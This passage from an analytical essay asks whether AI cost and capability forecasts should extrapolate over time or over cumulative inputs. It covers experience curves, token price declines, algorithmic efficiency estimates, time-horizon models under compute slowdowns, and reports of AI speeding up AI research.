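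The best candidate is a task done to a fixed standard, such as answering a set of exam questions with 60% accuracy, but the standard has to capture what users want. Developers have for years used pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, as a consistent measure. But Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in the work they can do.

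Cost is also ambiguous, because a developer pays for training once and for serving every time someone uses the model. Du puts the cost of training at $1 million to $400 million. If a model costs $100 million to train and $0.50 per million tokens to serve, then after 100 trillion tokens, training adds $1 per million tokens, for an average cost of $1.50. The average falls to $1.00 after 200 trillion tokens and $0.75 after 400 trillion. These declines of 33% and 25% per doubling involve no learning, since they come only from spreading the training cost over more tokens, and the developer will have to pay for training again to build the next model.

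The link between making units and learning is also weaker for AI software than for factory goods. Each new cargo ship needs steel and labour, but copying a model costs almost nothing. If an engineer finds a way to serve a model with half the computation, the company can install the new code on all its machines at once, and its cost per token halves regardless of how many tokens it has already served.

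### Falling prices, rising bills

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, came close to holding quality fixed. They combined archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on three benchmarks, or standard tests. They estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell, using models that had a higher score or a lower price than earlier ones. That cost fell about 5-fold a year on graduate-level science questions and 12-fold on competition mathematics. The estimate for software engineering was also about 5-fold, but it was based on so few models that the confidence interval included no fall.

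Some of this decline came from competition and cheaper chips. To remove the effect of shrinking margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so sellers have little power to charge a premium. Prices for these models fell nearly 5-fold a year on both the science and the mathematics tests. After dividing by the improvement in hardware, they attributed the remaining fall of about 3-fold a year to better algorithms. But the open-weight result depends on which models are included. When the sample included models that were neither better nor cheaper than earlier ones, prices on the science test fell about 1.2-fold a year, before adjusting for hardware.

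Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because the best models were larger and used far more tokens. Forecasters should therefore expect the price of last year's performance to fall steeply even as the cost of staying at the frontier rises steeply. On the science questions, progress at a constant cost per test was only about half as fast as overall progress.

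Du fitted exponential declines to 62 token prices from 2020 to 2026, one for each of three tiers of models, without holding quality fixed. Prices halved every 1.10 years in the economy tier and every 1.55 years in the middle tier. For flagship models, time explained only 3% of the variation in price (an R-squared of 0.031). The other two fits were also weak, at 19% and 31%. Du sorted the models into tiers by price and defined flagships as those above $5 per million tokens. The flagship trend is flat partly because this definition excludes any model whose price fell below that threshold.

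The strongest break in Du's series comes in May 2024, when OpenAI launched a cheaper model and the Chinese company DeepSeek entered the market at $0.14 per million tokens. Du interprets this as the point when competition replaced technology as the main cause of falling prices. Both studies estimate a yearly rate of decline, and neither relates prices to the number of tokens served, so even a perfect fit would have supported the generalised Moore's law without testing Wright's law.

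### Algorithmic efficiency and the size of the training run

Algorithmic efficiency avoids the problem of margins altogether. It is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance, and forecasters multiply it by physical compute to get effective compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated it by combining the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score. Within a family of models that share a training recipe, the score S rises with the logarithm of training compute F:

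S = k × ln F + q

where q is the quality of the recipe. Using three families of Meta's Llama models, Ho and colleagues put k at 0.168, and they found that q rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. A year of better recipes was therefore worth as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The number is fragile because k differed between the families, and the full range of estimates ran from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold a year.

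Other estimates vary just as widely. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list figures of 3, 3.5 and 10 times a year. They also report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 60 times a year by applying subjective weights to the trends at different capability levels.

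Some of the spread may exist because efficiency gains depend on how much compute a developer uses. For lack of data, Ho and colleagues assumed that they do not. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models of two designs, the Transformer, on which modern language models are based, and the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, they estimated that the move from LSTMs to early Transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352, and that a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data cut it by another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88% of the efficiency gains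 they could reconstruct. The other innovations they tested helped by about the same modest factor at every scale.

This creates a new version of the problem that Sahal's identity exposed. The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, or about two doublings. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, the advantage of a modern Transformer over an LSTM grows by 63% a year, even without further inventions. The compute that the Transformer needs, as a share of what an LSTM would need, therefore falls by about 21% with each doubling. This decline would look like a learning rate if plotted against cumulative training compute, but it would reflect a fixed property of the two designs. The gain depends on the size of the current run, so a laboratory that used the same compute on thousands of small runs would accumulate as much experience but miss most of the benefit.

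The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, or adjustable internal numbers, so the results must be extrapolated across four to five orders of magnitude in compute to reach the models of 2023. Gundlach and colleagues did not test improvements in training data, which Epoch AI's review considers another large source of progress. It also notes that AI capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if the gains come mainly from scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) adds that the distortion depends on the baseline. AI companies probably compare new methods with their own methods from a few months earlier, and growth in compute over that time would inflate the result only slightly.

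### Could serving more tokens make them cheaper?

Someone who believes in experience curves could accept all of this and still expect practice to make AI cheaper to run. Engineers who operate a busy service learn which steps waste time and can test fixes on real traffic. A company that serves more tokens also gains more from each percent it cuts from its costs. On this view, the curve should plot the cost of serving tokens at a fixed quality against the cumulative number served.

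One clear benefit of volume is an economy of scale rather than an effect of accumulated experience. Du notes that the cost of serving a token falls as a provider processes more requests together and keeps its chips busy. These savings depend on current traffic, so a provider that lost half its customers would lose some of the savings. Other savings came from design decisions that required no particular volume. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, which reduces computation per token about 18-fold.

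DeepSeek's prices are also evidence against the idea that each firm has to learn from its own production. In early 2025 the company, a recent entrant, offered its R1 reasoning model at $0.55 per million input tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 for its o1 model. Du concludes that OpenAI's price reflected market power more than cost. Alternatively, DeepSeek may have learned from other firms through published methods or shared software. The relevant experience would then be the whole industry's, and its effect, as with foundries, is hard to separate from the effect of time.

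To settle the matter, a researcher would need the serving costs and token volumes of several providers running the same open-weight model, ideally including one whose traffic changed for reasons unrelated to its costs.

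## What the critique means for compute-driven AI timelines

Many forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability start from the premise that capability depends on effective compute. They then break effective compute into three factors:

effective compute = spending × price-performance × algorithmic efficiency

The last premise is that a forecaster can extrapolate each factor. Combined with an estimate of how much effective compute the ability requires, these extrapolations give a date for when the ability will arrive. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* has this structure.

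The dates in a compute-driven timeline come only from extrapolating price-performance, algorithmic efficiency and spending, so a forecaster has to assume what drives each of them. Price-performance could improve with calendar time, as under the generalised Moore's law, or with cumulative chip production. Algorithmic efficiency could rise by some multiple every year, such as the sixfold that Ho and colleagues estimate, or it could depend on how much compute and labour go into research. Spending depends on what investors and companies decide, and its past growth cannot last long. If spending grew 3.5-fold a year, a developer that now pays $400 million for a training run would pay about $210 billion in five years.

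When spending slows, forecasts depend heavily on whether progress is driven by time or by cumulative inputs. If price-performance keeps rising by 49% a year and algorithmic efficiency keeps growing sixfold a year, effective compute will grow about ninefold a year even with flat spending. If both depend on cumulative inputs, they will slow too. Algorithmic efficiency might slow even if research continues as before, because some innovations, such as the Transformer, help more in larger training runs.

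Some of the past correlation between compute and capability could also be reverse causality, since better models bring in customers and investors, who pay for more compute.

### A worked slowdown

Suppose the cost of AI compute has fallen 33% a year while cumulative compute, the measure of experience, has grown 3.5-fold a year, roughly the recent figures for AI chips. On a logarithmic scale, cost fell at a rate m of 0.399 and experience grew at a rate r of 1.253. The equation m = h + br, where h is the time trend and b is the experience exponent, fits these data equally well with h = 0.399 and b = 0, with h = 0 and b = 0.318, or with the decline split evenly between the two effects.

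Now let the growth of cumulative compute drop to 1.4-fold a year, which lowers r to 0.336. The three explanations then give very different forecasts:

| Cause of the earlier decline | New yearly rate of decline, m | Cost after five years | Compute per dollar after five years | Years to a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 0.399 | 14% | 7.3-fold | 5.8 |
| Half time, half experience | 0.253 | 28% | 3.5-fold | 9.1 |
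| Experience alone | 0.107 | 59% | 1.7-fold | 21.5 |

This is a severe slowdown, but it does not require the chip industry to collapse. Cumulative compute grows 5.4-fold over five years, compared with 4.6-fold if yearly sales stayed at their current level.

The even split resembles what Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer found in American wartime production, but the split may differ for AI chips. The forecast-error formula for Wright's law would not reveal this problem, because it assumes that experience drives cost.

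### Time horizons under slower compute growth

Forecasters face the same choice when they extrapolate capability directly. A common measure of capability is an AI system's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the horizon for software tasks at 50% success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) asked how slower compute growth would affect this trend.

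In their model, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, A × F, where A is algorithmic efficiency and F is training compute. If each 1% increase in effective compute lengthens the horizon by γ%, then

growth of Y = γ × (growth of F + growth of A)

Algorithmic efficiency improves through experiments, which use an amount of compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures the returns to more experimental compute, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Dividing by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. That rate is steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so A must grow λ/β times as fast as E. If training and experiments also take fixed shares of total R&D compute, then

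growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon. This result depends on the assumption that experimental compute is the only input that limits algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues point out that this assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software ever faster without more hardware.

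The forecast uses estimates of OpenAI's R&D compute from 2018 to 2025, based on its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, with dollars converted into computing operations. It then applies OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, under which compute growth slows after about 2028. The forecast date for AI that can complete one-month tasks half the time moves from 2029 under simple extrapolation to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

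The OpenAI data are consistent with a pure time trend. Plotted against time on a logarithmic scale, compute and time horizon both form nearly straight lines with almost the same slope. A horizon that doubled on schedule regardless of compute would produce the same two lines, and so the same ratio of slopes. Sahal's identity applies here too, with time horizon in place of cost.

Hindcasting does not solve this problem. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) backtested six ways of predicting AI agents' performance, including methods that start from compute and from release date. But while compute grows steadily, backtests have as little power to distinguish between compute-based and date-based methods as they have to distinguish between Wright's law and Moore's law.

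Whitfill and colleagues have better evidence for part of their model. They compared language models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms stay nearly constant. Models trained with more compute had longer time horizons, and a single slope fitted the results fairly well over about four orders of magnitude. This counts against the extreme view that compute has no effect, but it does not test whether algorithms would improve more slowly with less compute. They acknowledge that the result fits other models as well as their own.

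Their estimate of γ, 0.454, can be used to estimate roughly how much the untested part matters. With compute and time horizon growing equally fast, extra training compute accounts for about 45% of the growth in the horizon and better algorithms for the other 55%. If algorithms improved at a fixed yearly rate regardless of compute, halving compute growth would slow the horizon's growth by about 23% instead of 50%.

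Other changes to the model have smaller or opposite effects. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45%. The comparison within model families also showed some signs of diminishing returns to training compute, and allowing for these lengthened the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven.

### Dates or inputs on the horizontal axis?

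A similar disagreement arose over *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and others. The model starts from METR's trend in AI time horizons over calendar time and uses the estimated growth of compute and human labour to convert it into a trend over effective compute. It then extends that trend until the horizon is long enough for an "automated coder", an AI that could replace an AI project's entire coding staff. The conversion makes little difference while compute and labour grow steadily, but it matters when their growth slows or when AI begins to contribute labour.

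In the December 2025 version, the model's median date for an automated coder was late 2030 with Lifland's settings and 2029 with Kokotajlo's. Lifland's own median was mid-2032, which allowed for possible mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Lifland gave a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arrival after 2085. Kokotajlo's own median was 2030.

The new model's date for a related milestone, the superhuman coder, was about five years later than the date from the team's previous model. Slower projected growth in compute and labour accounted for about one year of the difference, and adding experimental compute as an input accounted for about one more.

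The shape of the horizon trend mattered at least as much. The model assumes that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. Kokotajlo calculated that a plain exponential would delay the automated coder to 2034, though it would arrive in 2030 if the horizon kept doubling about every four months, as it had recently.

A commenter on the post argued that forecasters would do better to keep time on the horizontal axis until automated coders arrive, and gave semiconductors as an example. In a plot made with Anthropic's AI model Claude, semiconductor data up to 2010 tracked time slightly better than cumulative investment, so a forecaster in 1990 who relied on investment might have done worse than one who relied on time.

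One participant replied that if a massive change in investment would break the trend, a moderate change should shift it somewhat. Another cited Nagy and colleagues' study of 62 technologies and preferred Wright's law for new fields, but wondered what unit to use for AI, suggesting cumulative hours of chip use or total inference adjusted for quality as possibilities. Someone else thought an experience curve might suit the cost of tokens, but that time horizons depend on the scale of a model's inputs.

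The semiconductor plot is weak evidence for either side, because cumulative investment and time increased together for decades. The commenter conceded that cumulative investment would probably forecast progress better than time after 2010, but thought this was because investment slowed in response to the end of Moore's law. If so, a slowdown in both investment and progress would not show that investment had been driving progress.

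The argument that a moderate change should bend the trend is more persuasive, but it establishes only the direction of the effect. A participant in the exchange suggested that progress may depend heavily on steps that must happen in sequence. In that case, extra money would speed up progress only a little, and a moderate cut might bend the trend too little to notice.

### When AI speeds up AI research

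Both laws assume that progress has a stable relationship with either time or some input. AI that helps with AI research could change both relationships. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined whether this was already happening at Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

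A constant yearly rate cannot describe a rate that has doubled. Training compute also cannot explain the change if its relationship with capability stayed the same. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

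The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's combined benchmark score was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check whether the acceleration is due to AI.

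In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much faster researchers would have to be for effective compute to grow twice as fast. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to supply all of the extra growth. Algorithmic progress would have to be three times as fast if algorithms and training compute had contributed equally, and Cotra uses a range of two to three times. If research labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour must rise by the square of that range, or about four to nine times. Cotra's rough estimate for today is ten times as much labour, because the easiest improvements go first.

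In a model like Whitfill and colleagues', this would mean adding AI labour as an input that grows with effective compute. Progress could then accelerate without faster growth in hardware. Cotra's naive extrapolation, in which each speed-up helps produce the next, reaches superintelligence within a year. But this result depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how far extra labour can make up for scarce experimental compute.

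Two critics explain the same acceleration differently. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. Counting that increase in compute separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. The distinction between training and experimental compute is important to this omitted-variable argument. Still, an incentive to buy more compute is weaker evidence than a record of how much compute Anthropic's researchers used.

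The other explanation, raised as a question in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024, with later updates), is that Anthropic simply got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI, a year later. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, when AI could contribute little to research. Anthropic's progress sped up similarly only in late 2025. METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the late-2025 speed-up, but it believes that AI explains most of the acceleration now.

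If nostalgebraist is right, progress may settle into a new steady trend, and forecasters could use either law again with a different slope. If AI labour is the main cause, the slope could keep changing. A single doubling in speed is consistent with both explanations.

### Uncertain measurements

An experience curve also needs reliable measurements on both axes. Outsiders usually have to estimate the training compute of leading models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. Most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years.

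Errors in training compute estimates would distort the estimated growth rate if they increased over time, but not if every model were overestimated by the same factor. Suppose a forecaster believes training compute grew fivefold a year for three years, or 125-fold in total, but the estimate for the latest model is five times too high. The true growth was 25-fold, or about 2.9-fold a year. If effective compute grew 30-fold a year, the forecaster would infer a sixfold yearly improvement in algorithms when the true figure was about tenfold.

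Kaplan's account fits a METR employee's remark in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The employee saw gains in compute efficiency, rather than more compute, as a very large part of the acceleration in AI R&D.

If algorithms contributed more and training compute less, slower growth in the size of training runs should matter less than many forecasts imply. But compute as a whole may not matter less, because researchers also need it to test new algorithms. Kaplan still considers it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. In one version of their model, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training uses only a tenth of R&D compute. If so, a forecaster who tracks only the largest training runs could miss most of the compute that matters.

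Capability is also becoming harder to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem for the abilities that matter most to AI research. In 2025, Kokotajlo worried that METR might stop measuring time horizons by 2027 because longer tasks cost far more to build and to test on people. Forecasters might then be unable, when it matters most, to tell steady exponential growth from an acceleration.

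### The case for modelling compute anyway

The best defence of compute-based models is that their forecasts respond to changes in investment. A time trend gives the same forecast whether investors double their spending or governments limit the compute available for research. Having compute as an input allowed Whitfill and colleagues to release a web tool that converts any projected path of compute into a path of time horizons. It also allowed Tadepalli to conclude that limits on R&D compute would be more effective than METR's attribution suggests.

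Models with explicit inputs are also easier to correct. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes how Davidson's earlier Full Takeoff Model first predicted artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost everything, in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than assumed. Updating those inputs moved the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s, and anyone could see which assumptions had changed.

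The same post's claim that compute-based forecasting has a surprisingly good track record is less convincing. The post cites predictions by Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg that compared computers with the human brain. In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, then in 1999 changed the date to 2040. Kurzweil and Legg, writing around 2000, predicted the late 2020s. A few well-known forecasts cannot show that the method is generally reliable.

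To forecast a slowdown with a model that includes compute, the modeller still has to choose how strongly progress responds to compute, and the historical data allow a wide range of values. Forecasters who use a time trend instead implicitly set this response to zero.
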